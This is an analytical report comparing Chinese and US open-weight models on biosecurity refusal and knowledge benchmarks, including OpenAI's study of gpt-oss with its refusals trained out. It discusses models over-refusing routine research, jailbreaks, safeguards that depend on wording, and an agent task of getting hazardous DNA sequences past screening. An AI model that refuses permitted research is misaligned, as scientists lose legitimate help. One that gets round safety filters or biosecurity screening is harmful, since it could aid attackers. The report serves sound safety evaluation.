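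So Amodei's phrase for R1, "absolutely no blocks", would be wrong for GLM-5.2. Its refusals can seem strong or absent depending on how the tester phrases the request. But the hacking comparison doesn't isolate the effect of wording, because the 30 requests were single messages and the 10 tasks were long exercises in which the model used software tools. A cleaner experiment would ask the model the same technical question twice, once with a stated harmful purpose and once without. None of these evaluations reports such a comparison for a Chinese model in biology.

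For US models, *BioSecBench-Refusal* offers more direct evidence about biology. It has 46 tasks with a hidden hazard and 61 routine tasks that its experts adapted from published research. In one hazardous task, the user requests help producing an unnamed protein, and only the attached sequence reveals that it is a toxin. In one routine task, the user names a snake toxin and requests molecules that would bind to it, as someone developing an antivenom would.

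Across 16 combinations of a model and the software that runs it as an agent, refusal rates ranged from 1% to 62% on hazardous tasks and from 7% to 74% on routine research tasks. Nearly every combination refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones. Combinations that refused more hazardous tasks also tended to refuse more routine ones (the correlation was 0.91, where 1 is perfect). *BioSecBench-Refusal* takes this as a sign that the filters react to surface features of a request, such as the word "pathogen", and miss dangers that someone would have to infer from the data.

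When asked to judge the risk of hazardous tasks instead of doing them, GPT-5.5 and Grok rejected between 14.5% and 19.6% of the tasks, compared with 13% before. This result is preliminary because the filters had blocked so many requests that few cases were left to compare.

The benchmark covers models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, but no Chinese or open-weight ones, so its results can't show that GLM-5.2 has the same weakness. They do show that dependence on wording isn't unique to Chinese models. They also make refusal rates weaker evidence of safety, because safeguards that respond to stated intent will mostly stop people who state it. A capable attacker who asks technical questions may look much like a scientist.

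High refusal rates on plainly worded requests don't guarantee resistance to jailbreaks either. The Next Web reports that the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work across many different requests, in Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5. Google and xAI can fix such a flaw for all their users at once, but Z.ai can fix its open models only on its own service.

### The cost to legitimate research

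Making a model refuse more hazardous requests can also make it refuse harmless ones. This problem appears small for most models, which answered over 98% of BioTIER's 144 harmless prompts. The main exceptions were the strictest models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused about 24% of the harmless prompts and Claude Opus 4.7 about 21%. Most of these refusals were on topics close to the hazardous ones, such as general virology or biosafety, and few were on ordinary biology.

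When Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate for hazardous prompts rose by 28 points, the share of harmless prompts it answered changed by no more than about 2 points. SecureBio cites this as evidence that a developer can make a model safer without making it less useful. A model with a low refusal rate for hazardous prompts may also refuse some harmless ones. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 refused fewer than 30% of the hazardous prompts and between 2% and 5% of the harmless ones.

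*BioSecBench-Refusal* reports higher refusal rates, of up to 74% on tasks from published research. The difference is probably due to the tasks. BioTIER's harmless prompts are mostly short and conceptual, whereas the routine tasks in *BioSecBench-Refusal* ask an agent to analyse data or design something, and a single refusal along the way can end the whole job. Some of those tasks might also belong among the 149 prompts that BioTIER expects models to refuse to ordinary users, which include questions about general methods of virus engineering. Helping with them would then lower a model's score on BioTIER but raise it on *BioSecBench-Refusal*.

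This disagreement affects how to read the results for Chinese models. BioTIER's 249 catastrophe prompts are the clearest case for refusal, and it is hard to justify answering most of them as useful to science. A developer could reasonably let its model answer dual-use tasks like SaferAI's, especially if its users include working biologists. But a company that hosts its model can check who those biologists are before giving them access, whereas Z.ai can't check who downloads GLM-5.2 and runs it privately.

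## Tests of what the models know

Unlike BioTIER, knowledge benchmarks check whether a model's answers are right. The broadest comparison of Chinese and other open-weight models on these benchmarks is in the *Beam Model Technical Report* from Reflection, a US company that announced Beam, its first open-weight model, in October 2026. The report gives scores for 13 models on four biology benchmarks from SecureBio and a public chemistry benchmark. Chinese models came first on four of the five, though with almost no lead in virology. Beam narrowly beat them on the fifth, which covers the pathogens of most concern.

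### What the benchmarks ask

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) measures how well a model can help with laboratory problems. Each question describes an experiment, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 virologists contributed more than 500 questions from their own work. Other experts reviewed each question, and SecureBio removed any that non-experts could answer with a web search, which left 322. The July 2026 version, which Reflection used, has 279 questions, of which 107 need no image. SecureBio excluded material it considered too hazardous, so the test covers standard laboratory methods, some of which could also help an attacker.

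SecureBio modelled two text-only tests on the VCT. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) has 100 questions about laboratory work with pathogens that biosecurity experts chose for their potential use in weapons. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) has 200 questions about methods that any molecular biology laboratory needs. World-Class Biology (WCB), which is more academic, has 96 questions that require the model to interpret research findings in its own words, using knowledge that only a few specialists have. The HPCT, MBCT and WCB are non-public, according to SecureBio's *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026), so developers can't easily train a model on the questions.

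The VCT, HPCT and MBCT use exact-match scoring. Each question lists four to ten statements, and a model gets credit only if it selects every correct statement and no incorrect one. A random guess would be right about one time in 16 on a question with four statements, and one time in 1,024 on a question with ten.

Exact matching also magnifies small differences in knowledge. Suppose a question has six statements and a model judges each one correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others. It then gets the whole question right 53% of the time (0.9⁶), which is about Beam's score on the VCT. Someone who judges each statement correctly 77% of the time gets the whole question right 21% of the time (0.77⁶), which is the experts' score. So getting 13 more statements right in every hundred could produce a score two and a half times as high.

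The experts averaged just 21.1% on the VCT's text questions, even though, unlike the models, they answered only questions that matched their own specialities. SecureBio's reference scores for experts are 31% on the HPCT and 33% on the MBCT, both above the median expert's score, and 14% on WCB, above the mean for biologists with doctorates.

The strict scoring explains part of these low numbers, and disagreement among virologists probably explains another part. Each VCT answer key is the consensus of a few experts. SecureBio found that individual virologists often disagree with this consensus, while leading models are surprisingly good at identifying it. In a few cases the models consistently disagreed with the key, which may mean the key is wrong. So a model that beats the experts on the VCT agrees with a panel more often than a single specialist does, but it may not be more useful in a laboratory.

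WMDP-Chem is the chemistry part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. Each question has four options, so guessing gives 25%. Reflection gave each model a question followed by the word "Answer:" and recorded which of the letters A to D the model rated the most probable continuation. A model can't refuse under this method, because it writes nothing, but it also can't reason before answering. WMDP-Chem therefore comes closer than the biology tests to measuring what a model has stored from its training. But the questions are public, so some models may have seen them during training.

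### Scores for 13 open-weight models

Eight of the 13 models are Chinese: Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Kimi K2.6, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, and DeepSeek's V4 Pro, V4 Flash and V4.1 Flash. The other five, none of which appears to be Chinese, are Beam, Muse Glimmer, Inkling 1T, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. The table shows some of their scores.

| Model | Chinese | VCT (text) | HPCT | MBCT | WCB | WMDP-Chem |
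|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Yes | 50.5% | 60% | 59.3% | 47.9% | 77% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | Yes | – | 60% | 59% | 43.4% | – |
| GLM-5.2 | Yes | 56.4% | 60.7% | – | – | 77.5% |
| GLM-5.3 | Yes | – | – | – | 37.5% | 78.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Yes | 52% | – | – | 38.2% | – |
| Inkling 1T | No | 55.5% | – | 51.8% | – | – |
| Beam | No | 52% | 61% | 48.5% | 37.9% | 62.4% |
| Expert reference | – | 21.1% | 31% | 33% | 14% | – |

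A Chinese model came first on four of the five tests, but this is little evidence that country of origin matters. Eight of the 13 models are Chinese, so a Chinese model would be expected to come first on about three of the tests even if origin made no difference.

Many of the gaps are also too small to mean much. Reflection ran each model three times on the VCT's 107 text questions, and GLM-5.2 got 14 more of the 321 attempts right than Beam did, a lead of about 4 points. With so few questions, each score has a margin of error of up to 9 points either way. The margin for a gap between two models is probably smaller, because they all answered the same questions, but a 4-point lead could easily be luck. On the HPCT, all 13 models scored between 48.3% and 61%, and the top five were within a point of each other. The gaps that look real are Kimi K3's 11-point lead over Beam on the MBCT and the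 roughly 15-point lead of GLM and Kimi over Beam in chemistry.

Reflection also tested the models as agents, giving them software tools and ten DNA-design tasks. GLM-5.2, Inkling 1T and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 100%, while Beam scored 82.1% and ranked eleventh. Eleven of the models solved every task at least once in three attempts, so the test was probably too easy to separate them.

### General ability, size and country of origin

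Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max lead on the MBCT and WCB, but their size and strong general ability could explain both results without any special Chinese strength in biology. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many academic subjects, Kimi K3 scored 46.9% and Qwen 3.8 Max 43.6%, compared with Beam's 36%. Larger models also tend to retain more facts, and Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and Qwen 3.8 Max 2.4 trillion, while Beam has about half a trillion.

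General ability explains the virology results less well. Inkling 1T scored only 29.7% on Humanity's Last Exam, but it beat Kimi K3 by 5 points on the VCT. Beam came first on the HPCT despite middling general performance. Some of this mismatch is probably noise, and some may come from differences in training data that no developer has described.

The Chinese lead was narrower on hazardous topics than on general biology, the opposite of what we would expect if the capability hypothesis were right. On the two general biology tests, the best Chinese model beat the best of the other models by at least 7 points (MBCT) and at least 4.5 points (WCB). On the two tests of hazardous topics, it led by 0.9 points on the VCT and trailed by 0.3 on the HPCT.

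The HPCT scores are so close together that faulty answer keys or a few very hard questions may be limiting the scores of all the leading models. This could hide a real Chinese lead in pathogen work, but the results show no sign of one.

GLM-5.2's 15-point lead over Beam on WMDP-Chem is harder to explain, because the two models are close on general measures of knowledge. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Beam scored 90.6% and GLM-5.2 scored 91.2%. On SimpleQA Verified, which tests recall of facts, Beam scored 41.8% and GLM-5.2 scored 40.9%.

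It seems unlikely that Reflection caused the gap by removing hazardous chemistry from Beam's training data, because it describes filtering for individual harms as something it will do in future. The public questions may have been in the Chinese models' training data. Scoring models by the probability they give to an answer letter may also suit some better than others, especially since developers now train their models to reason at length before they answer. Or GLM and Kimi may have more knowledge of this chemistry. A test of harmless chemistry, scored in the same way, would help to separate these explanations. WMDP-Chem is the best support for the capability hypothesis in Reflection's data, but it concerns chemical weapons, not biological ones.

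Results from the two GLM models suggest that this knowledge comes mostly from the main training run. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai made GLM-5.3 by training GLM-5.2 further, without changing its design. GLM-5.3 scores 61% on DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, which is 17 points higher than GLM-5.2, but its WMDP-Chem score is only 0.7 points higher. A new release can therefore be much better at some tasks without having noticeably more knowledge about weapons.

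### The gap to closed models

Reflection's comparison covers 13 models, all open-weight, so it doesn't measure how far they trail the best closed ones. Most estimates of that gap use general tests. CAISI (2026) estimated in May that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the US frontier, because it performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was then about eight months old. CAISI estimated each model's ability from the tasks it solved, assuming that the chance of solving a task rises with the model's ability relative to the task's difficulty and is one half when the two are equal. In July, CAISI placed GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2, a model six months older.

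CAISI combined tests of hacking, software engineering, science, mathematics and, in May, abstract reasoning. It did not test knowledge of biological weapons in either report. A model eight months behind overall could be further behind or closer in biology.

The gap in scientific knowledge seems smaller in CAISI's results. On FrontierScience, which covers physics, chemistry and biology, V4 Pro scored 74%, compared with 72% for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, and 79% for GPT-5.5. V4 Pro did far worse on long, practical computer tasks. On CAISI's private test of rewriting software in another programming language, it scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. These weaknesses account for much of the eight-month gap, and they may matter less to someone with questions about a laboratory problem.

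Other estimates of the general gap differ, partly because they use different benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research group, finds that open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts the gap at 8 to 10 months on private tests and 4 to 6 months on public ones. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, its V4 Pro model looked about two months behind.

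One likely reason is that developers tune their models to tests they can see. Jack Clark suspects this of Kimi K3, which he describes as brittle in his newsletter Import AI (2026), though he works at Anthropic, a competitor of Kimi's developer, Moonshot. Such tuning can't easily explain Kimi K3's lead on the MBCT and WCB, because those tests are private, but it could explain the Chinese models' lead on WMDP-Chem, which is public.

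SecureBio's tests allow a more direct comparison in biology. In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's biology filter switched off.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Best open-weight model in Reflection's comparison |
|---|---|---|
| HPCT | 64.7% | 61% (Beam) |
| MBCT | 56.2% | 59.3% (Kimi K3) |
| WCB | 53.2% | 47.9% (Kimi K3) |

By the autumn, the best open-weight models were within about 5 points of OpenAI's April scores, and Kimi K3 was ahead in molecular biology. GPT-5.5 also scored 52% on the VCT, but SecureBio included the questions with images, so that score isn't comparable with Reflection's.

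The other rows are only roughly comparable, because SecureBio and Reflection ran the tests separately and the HPCT questions may have changed between April and July. For WCB, Reflection had Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.2 and gpt-oss-120b vote on whether each answer was correct. All three were also being graded, and language models sometimes favour answers that resemble their own. They had a detailed marking scheme for each question, which should limit any such bias.

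WCB also gives a reason to doubt that GLM's general parity with GPT-5.2 extends to biology. GPT-5.2 correctly answered 56.2% of the WCB questions it didn't refuse. It refused about 16%, so its score on the full set would be about 47%, counting refusals as wrong. GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, scored 37.5%. Z.ai's models therefore do worse against GPT-5.2 on this test than they do overall, whereas they should do better if they were unusually strong in biology.

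Vals AI's *BioMysteryBench leaderboard*, a newer comparison, ranks both closed and Chinese models on a biology benchmark. Claude Sonnet 5.5 leads with 81.1%. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model on the list, scores 75.6%, slightly above OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol. Kimi is behind the leaders but ahead of some current US models, roughly as its general ability would suggest.

### Earlier scores on the VCT

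DeepSeek-R1 scored 38.6% on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), compared with an average of 22.6% for human virologists, according to Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report by the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank. The think tank presents this as part of the threat from Chinese AI, but US models had passed the experts earlier. SecureBio found that Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, from February 2024, was the first model to beat the median virologist, and that Anthropic's October 2024 model scored 33.6%.

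In *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, Justen (2025) tested 27 models and found that by April 2025 OpenAI's o3 did twice as well as expert virologists on the VCT's text questions. R1's VCT score therefore looks ordinary for a strong model of its time.

It also makes R1 look closer to its US rivals than Anthropic's pathogen evaluations did, where R1 scored about a third as high as Claude Sonnet 3.7. The tests may measure different things, since SecureBio kept the most hazardous material out of the VCT. R1 also can't read images, so its 38.6% presumably covers only the text questions, while SecureBio's figures for the early Google and Anthropic models cover the full test.

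### When a refusal counts as a wrong answer

SecureBio's results for Claude Opus 4 show how much refusals can lower a knowledge score. Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the HPCT, so it would have scored below 10% on the whole test even if all its answers had been correct, compared with 31% for experts. But on the questions it answered, which may have been the easier ones, it was more accurate than GPT-5.5.

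Reflection counted refusals separately on only one of the four biology knowledge tests, WCB. Beam refused 4.9% of the questions on that test, the second-highest rate of the 13 models. Leaving out those questions raises its accuracy from 37.9% to 39.8% and its rank from eighth to sixth. On the other three tests, the VCT, HPCT and MBCT, Reflection marked refusals as wrong answers and did not report how many there were.

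This could exaggerate the Chinese models' knowledge relative to the others', because the open-weight models that refuse most on BioTIER are not Chinese. Correcting for it would narrow the Chinese lead further. The effect on Beam is probably small, since Beam came first on the HPCT despite refusing almost two-thirds of BioTIER's hazardous prompts. Laboratory troubleshooting questions apparently don't look dangerous enough to trigger many refusals from Beam.

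Formatting can also lower a model's score. Reflection instructed models to write their chosen letters after a placeholder that began with a dollar sign, and some models copied the sign into their answers. The scoring software treated those answers as missing until Reflection changed it to ignore the sign. A model also got no credit if it reached its text limit before answering, even if it could have answered correctly.

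### Whether high scores mean more danger

In June 2025, Ho and Berg of Epoch AI reviewed the biological risk tests of eight leading developers. They found that models had quickly matched or passed human experts on almost every public benchmark. Models were close to the maximum score on many of them, but could still score higher on the VCT. Ho and Berg consider high scores ambiguous, though such scores would be alarming if the benchmarks measured the ability to help make a weapon.

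Ho and Berg discuss two objections to the claim that language models add much to the risk. One is that laboratory work depends on physical skill, which people learn by practising and written questions can't test. Ho and Berg think this objection may be somewhat overstated. Virologists don't seem to regard manual skill as a much bigger obstacle than the others, and some of laboratories' unwritten knowledge can be put into words, as the VCT does.

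The other objection is that making a virus requires a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed. People who worry more about the risk reply that many people already have access to such laboratories, and that some routes to a weapon may not need one. Ho and Berg concluded that the tests did not provide strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to build biological weapons, but did not rule it out. They therefore thought Anthropic was largely justified in adding its stricter protections to Claude Opus 4.

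Later evidence supports their caution about high scores. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports a mid-2025 laboratory trial in which language models helped novices less than many experts had predicted. Mueller and Donoughe, whose organisation sells access to several of these benchmarks, also say it is still unclear how scores translate into real-world risk.

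Ho and Berg had found no published biological risk tests from DeepSeek or Alibaba, nor from the non-Chinese developers Mistral and xAI. Reflection's comparison helps fill that gap for Chinese models, but Reflection has an interest in the result, because high scores for its rivals strengthen its argument that Beam adds almost nothing to the risk from existing open-weight models. However, it also reported that Beam came first on the HPCT, which does not support that argument.

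The doubts about benchmarks apply to US and Chinese models alike. If a 60% score on the HPCT is weak evidence of whether Kimi K3 could help an attacker, a 61% score is equally weak evidence of whether Beam could. The scores are therefore more useful for comparing models than for judging how dangerous any of them is. Low scores would have been reassuring, but even the weakest model on the HPCT scored well above the reference score for experts.

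## Tests of knowledge and refusal on the same models

Clark's test of 24 weaponization questions recorded how often R1-0528 answered, but not how often its answers were correct. Most knowledge benchmarks score a model's answers without testing whether it would help someone who wanted to do harm. Combining the two kinds of result from different sources can mislead, because the testers may have used different copies of a model or different filters.

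Suppose a Chinese open model scores 52% on a virology test and refuses 30% of hazardous requests. That result fits the capability, refusal and open-model hypotheses. Now suppose a US open model of similar general ability takes the same two tests. If it scores only 35% in virology, the capability hypothesis gains support. If it scores 52% and refuses 65% of the hazardous requests, the two models differ in refusal training, and openness can't explain the difference because both are open. If it scores 52% and refuses 30%, the Chinese model is not unusual, and the open-model hypothesis looks more likely.

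Testers can measure both knowledge and refusal on the same models in two ways. They can use one set of questions to measure knowledge and a more hazardous set to measure refusal, as Reflection did with its 13 open-weight models. Or they can put the same hazardous questions to a model that refuses and to a version that does not, as OpenAI had done more than a year earlier.

### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

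In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. Before the release, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous someone else could make the larger model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out that developers of earlier open models had reported how often the released version refused, even though a determined attacker would alter that version. They therefore tested three versions of gpt-oss-120b: one almost as released, one without refusals, and one without refusals that they had also trained to do well in biology using a web browser. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a seven-figure computing budget who could not build such a model from scratch.

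The clearest result came from Gryphon Free Response, a set of long-form questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. A language model grades the answers against detailed marking schemes, and human experts score about 20%. The released version of gpt-oss scored 0.0 because it refused every question, so its score doesn't measure what it knew. The version trained for biology beat the experts, and its score was within noise of those of three Chinese open models: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking.

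Refusals therefore seem to account for most of the gap between the released gpt-oss and the Chinese models on this test. The biology training may have contributed too, but Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the loss of refusals and the use of the browser. They also found that removing a model's refusals need not lower its scores on general science questions, which makes it less likely that the retraining damaged gpt-oss's knowledge.

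The gap between gpt-oss's 0.0 and the Chinese models' scores exaggerates how much more help an ordinary user would have got from the Chinese models. The other models also refused some of the questions, but OpenAI got round those refusals before scoring them and did not do the same for the released gpt-oss. The Chinese models would have scored lower as released.

OpenAI used three other biology tests, on which the released gpt-oss rarely refused. The version retrained for biology scored about the same as Kimi K2 on questions of tacit knowledge and slightly better than R1-0528 at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. The largest difference was on TroubleshootingBench, where both the released and the retrained gpt-oss clearly beat all three Chinese models. That test covers errors in procedures that scientists with doctorates had used themselves and that are not available online. On SecureBio's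 knowledge tests, the retrained versions averaged about 3 to 5 points more than R1-0528 with browsing. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out too late for that comparison.

None of these results suggests that the Chinese models had unusual knowledge, but most of them can't rule it out. OpenAI gave the Chinese models no extra biology training, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that this underestimates what an attacker could get from them. With that training, Kimi K2 might have outscored the retrained gpt-oss. TroubleshootingBench is better evidence against unusual knowledge, because gpt-oss outscored the Chinese models on it even without the extra training.

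OpenAI used the study to help decide whether to release gpt-oss, so it had an interest in finding that the model added little to what was already available. But the lopsided training made gpt-oss look more capable relative to its rivals, which worked against that finding. The tie on Gryphon Free Response is therefore fairly credible evidence that gpt-oss was not ahead on that test, but weaker evidence that the Chinese models were not ahead.

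The study also tested whether unfiltered Chinese models could gain a lead if US developers filtered hazardous biology out of their training data. OpenAI had filtered such material from the data for gpt-oss and roughly halved several biology datasets. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with its own o4-mini, which performs about as well on general tests but was trained without the same cuts to its biology data. With refusals trained out of both models, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability predicted. This filtering therefore did not noticeably weaken the US model, though a stricter filter might.

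### Refusal and knowledge in 13 open-weight models

The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives BioTIER refusal rates for the same 13 models as its knowledge scores. Muse Glimmer refused 77.1% of the 398 high-risk prompts, Beam 64.6% and gpt-oss-120b 61.3%. The other ten models, which are the eight Chinese models, Inkling 1T and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, each refused 35.9% or fewer. In the run by Marshall and colleagues, GLM-5.2 and the Qwen, Kimi and DeepSeek models each refused about a third of the prompts or fewer.

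The table pairs Reflection's refusal rates with scores on two of its knowledge tests, the VCT and the HPCT. For models outside the top five on the HPCT, it gives only a range.

| Model | Chinese | Refused on BioTIER | VCT (text) | HPCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Glimmer | No | 77.1% | – | 48–60% |
| Beam | No | 64.6% | 52% | 61% |
| gpt-oss-120b | No | 61.3% | – | 48–60% |
| Inkling 1T | No | 35.9% or less | 55.5% | 48–60% |
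| Nemotron 3 Ultra | No | 35.9% or less | – | 48–60% |
| GLM-5.2 | Yes | 35.9% or less | 56.4% | 60.7% |
| Kimi K3 | Yes | 35.9% or less | 50.5% | 60% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | Yes | 35.9% or less | – | 60% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Yes | 35.9% or less | 52% | 48–60% |

The most useful comparison is between Beam and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which have the same virology score, although Beam refuses at least 28 percentage points more of the hazardous prompts. GLM-5.2 and Beam have almost the same HPCT score and differ in refusals by a similar amount. Inkling 1T, which isn't Chinese, resembles GLM-5.2 in both virology and refusals. So models with about the same knowledge can have very different refusal rates, and low refusal rates are not unique to Chinese models.

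The strict form of the open-model hypothesis, that all competent open models refuse few requests, is false for models as people download them. Three of the 13 models refuse most of the high-risk prompts, and one of those three came first on the HPCT. The weaker claim that most competent open models refuse few requests still holds in this group, because ten of the 13 do. However, eight of those ten are Chinese, so this result depends heavily on which models Reflection chose.

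In this sample, a model's country of origin gives some indication of how often it refuses. All eight Chinese models are in the low-refusal group, compared with two of the other five. If country made no difference, there would be about a 3.5% chance that all three high-refusal models were non-Chinese. That calculation treats the eight Chinese models as independent, but they come from only four developers, who probably train successive models in similar ways. Counting one result per developer raises the chance to about 12%. It is therefore plausible that recent open Chinese models tend to refuse less, but this sample is too small to establish it. Some models from Mistral and Meta also refused little in Marshall and colleagues' run, which is evidence against a simple division by country.

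### Refusals as a developer's choice

If neither nationality nor openness determines the refusal rate, the most likely remaining explanation is how much each developer wanted its model to refuse and how hard it worked on that. Beam shows that safety training need not take much of a developer's effort. Reflection trained one version of the model for capability and another for safety and general behaviour, then merged the two. For the second version, safety examples made up 1.6% of the data in the first stage of training, and safety tasks had a weight of 5% in the next stage. These shares leave out the work of writing a policy and finding the model's weak points, which may be the harder part. But a company that can train a model like Kimi K3 could probably do that work too.

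Beam's refusals don't seem to have reduced its knowledge much either, since it led on the HPCT. The more likely drawback is that models also refuse harmless requests, but they rarely did so on BioTIER's 144 benign prompts. Beam answered 97.2% of them, and the other 12 models answered between 97.7% and 100%. The models with high refusal rates were therefore not refusing everything that mentioned a virus.

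Beam turned away harmless requests more often on Reflection's own safety tests, which cover many kinds of harm. It refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and answered 81.5% of harmless ones. In one training stage, the safety version refused 8.3% more harmful requests and answered 10.5% fewer harmless ones, in relative terms. The later merging stage reversed part of the increase in refusals and most of the drop in answers to harmless requests. A developer that cares more about answering harmless requests could reasonably choose a different balance.

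That choice may be easier with larger models. When Reflection applied the same safety training to models with 100 billion and 501 billion parameters, it found that the larger one wrongly refused harmless requests about half as often and handled harmful requests only slightly worse. Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max are several times larger than Beam, so if the pattern continues, their developers could add refusals while blocking fewer harmless requests than Reflection did.

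Some of these developers may not have deliberately chosen a low refusal rate. A model may refuse few biology questions because its developer decided that scientists should get answers, was in a hurry, or had nobody on the team who knew which questions to worry about. The refusal rates can't distinguish these reasons, but all of them differ from being unable to train the model to refuse.

### Objections to Reflection's comparison

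Reflection was testing its own product, Beam, but the main inference doesn't depend on Beam's results. Muse Glimmer and gpt-oss-120b refused more than 60% of the prompts, while Inkling 1T and Nemotron 3 Ultra were in the same group as the Chinese models. Reflection also reported that Muse Glimmer refused more than Beam did.

SecureBio makes BioTIER available to developers, and Marshall and colleagues warn that a developer could train a model with the benchmark in mind. This could inflate the refusal rate of any of the three strict models. They kept back some prompts that could help detect such training. If a developer had trained on similar prompts, a high score would still show that the developer could make an open model refuse them, but the model might refuse other kinds of hazardous questions less often.

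The judges are a more serious problem. The jury of Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.2 and gpt-oss-120b that graded WCB also decided which replies were refusals, so two of the three judges were Chinese and all three judged their own replies. Marshall and colleagues put the prompts to some of the same models but used three US models as judges, so their run offers a check. GLM-5.2's refusal rate was at most 2.5 points higher in Reflection's run, so the choice of judges made little difference for that model, at least in the direction that would matter most. But gpt-oss-120b refused 61.3% of the prompts in Reflection's run and 47.1% in SecureBio's.

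How the two tests handled empty replies may explain part of that difference. Reflection counted a blank reply as a refusal, while SecureBio's judges also looked at the model's reasoning. If gpt-oss sometimes worked out an answer and then returned nothing, it would look stricter in Reflection's run. gpt-oss may also have judged its own replies leniently, though it had only one of the three votes. The two tests may also have used different settings.

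The size of the gap between open models is uncertain. In SecureBio's run, gpt-oss-120b leads GLM-5.2 by about 14 points, and in Reflection's by at least 25, though the order is the same in both. Even if Reflection's method also added 14 points to Beam's score, subtracting them would leave Beam refusing about half of the prompts, a much larger share than any Chinese open model refused in either run.

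BioTIER also measures refusals against a single policy, which SecureBio wrote with outside experts. Someone who disagrees with that policy might call a low-scoring model more useful to scientists. But Beam ranked second on both the prompts about exploitable research and those about catastrophic harm, so its rank doesn't depend on the more disputed set.

Beam's results suggest that its refusals don't closely follow SecureBio's ranking of danger. It refused 62.9% of the catastrophe prompts and 67.3% of the research prompts, although SecureBio considers the catastrophe prompts more dangerous. Perhaps the research prompts more often name dangerous organisms, or Reflection's policy uses different criteria for what to refuse. A test based on a different policy could therefore rank the 13 models differently.

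### A hazardous task that Beam did not refuse

A high refusal rate on BioTIER doesn't guarantee that a model will refuse a hazardous task. Reflection also gave the 13 models a task from SecureBio in which an AI agent has to get DNA sequences of concern past screening software. Beam did not refuse in any of its attempts. BioTIER consists of single questions, while the agent works through a long task with software tools, and Beam's safety training evidently did not carry over to the agent task. An attacker would not have met fewer refusals on this task by switching from Beam to a Chinese model.

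The attacker might have gained some capability. Kimi K3 had the highest average score, 46.2%, compared with 31.2% for Inkling 1T, 27.9% for Beam and 25.1% for Nemotron 3 Ultra. Beam came eleventh, and at least seven of the nine models ranked above Inkling are Chinese. These results are some of the better evidence in Reflection's data that Chinese models add to the risk through capability and not only by refusing less, because the task is hazardous and refusals do not explain Beam's low score.

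It isn't strong evidence, though. With eight Chinese models among 13, at least seven of the top nine would be Chinese about 12% of the time by chance. The test had only ten sequences, and the jury that scored it, which also judged refusals, had two Chinese members. Beam also rose to fifth place, with 51.6%, when Reflection counted only each model's best attempt at each sequence. So Beam could often do the task but did it unreliably, which suggests a weakness in carrying out long tasks more than a lack of biological knowledge. Reflection's results for harmless agent work would be the natural comparison, since a Chinese lead of the same size there would mean the lead isn't specific to biology.

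### Knowledge tests that provoke few refusals

Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) makes a smaller comparison between one Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, and three US models. Meta was deciding whether to release its Code World Model, a fairly small open model for programming, and wanted to know whether it exceeded what was already available. All four models have open weights, and Meta did not retrain any of them to remove refusals.

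| Model | HPCT | VCT (text) | WMDP-Bio | WMDP-Chem | Refused on WMDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 48.1% | 40.7% | 86.3% | 73.3% | 0.6% (biology), 1.7% (chemistry) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 39.4% | 27.3% | 86.4% | 76.5% | None |
| Qwen3-Coder | 33.2% | 25.7% | 83.2% | 65.9% | None |
| Code World Model | 31.2% | 23.8% | 78.1% | 64.6% | None |

The model that refused most, gpt-oss-120b, was also the best or nearly the best on every test in the table. Qwen3-Coder scored lower than both gpt-oss and Llama 4 Maverick on all four tests. The margins of error on the HPCT and VCT are between 6 and 9 points, so on those two tests only the gap between Qwen3-Coder and gpt-oss is likely to be real. Qwen3-Coder's results don't support the capability hypothesis, but it was built for programming and so is a poor representative of what Chinese developers can do in biology.

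The best support for that hypothesis in Reflection's knowledge tests is that GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 scored about 15 points higher than Beam on WMDP-Chem. But Meta's chemistry scores suggest that high scores aren't particular to Chinese models, and Beam's may just be low. In Meta's test, the US model Llama 4 Maverick scored 76.5%, almost the same as GLM-5.2 in Reflection's, while the Chinese model Qwen3-Coder scored closer to Beam. The two sets of scores aren't strictly comparable, because Meta had the models write out their answers and Reflection did not.

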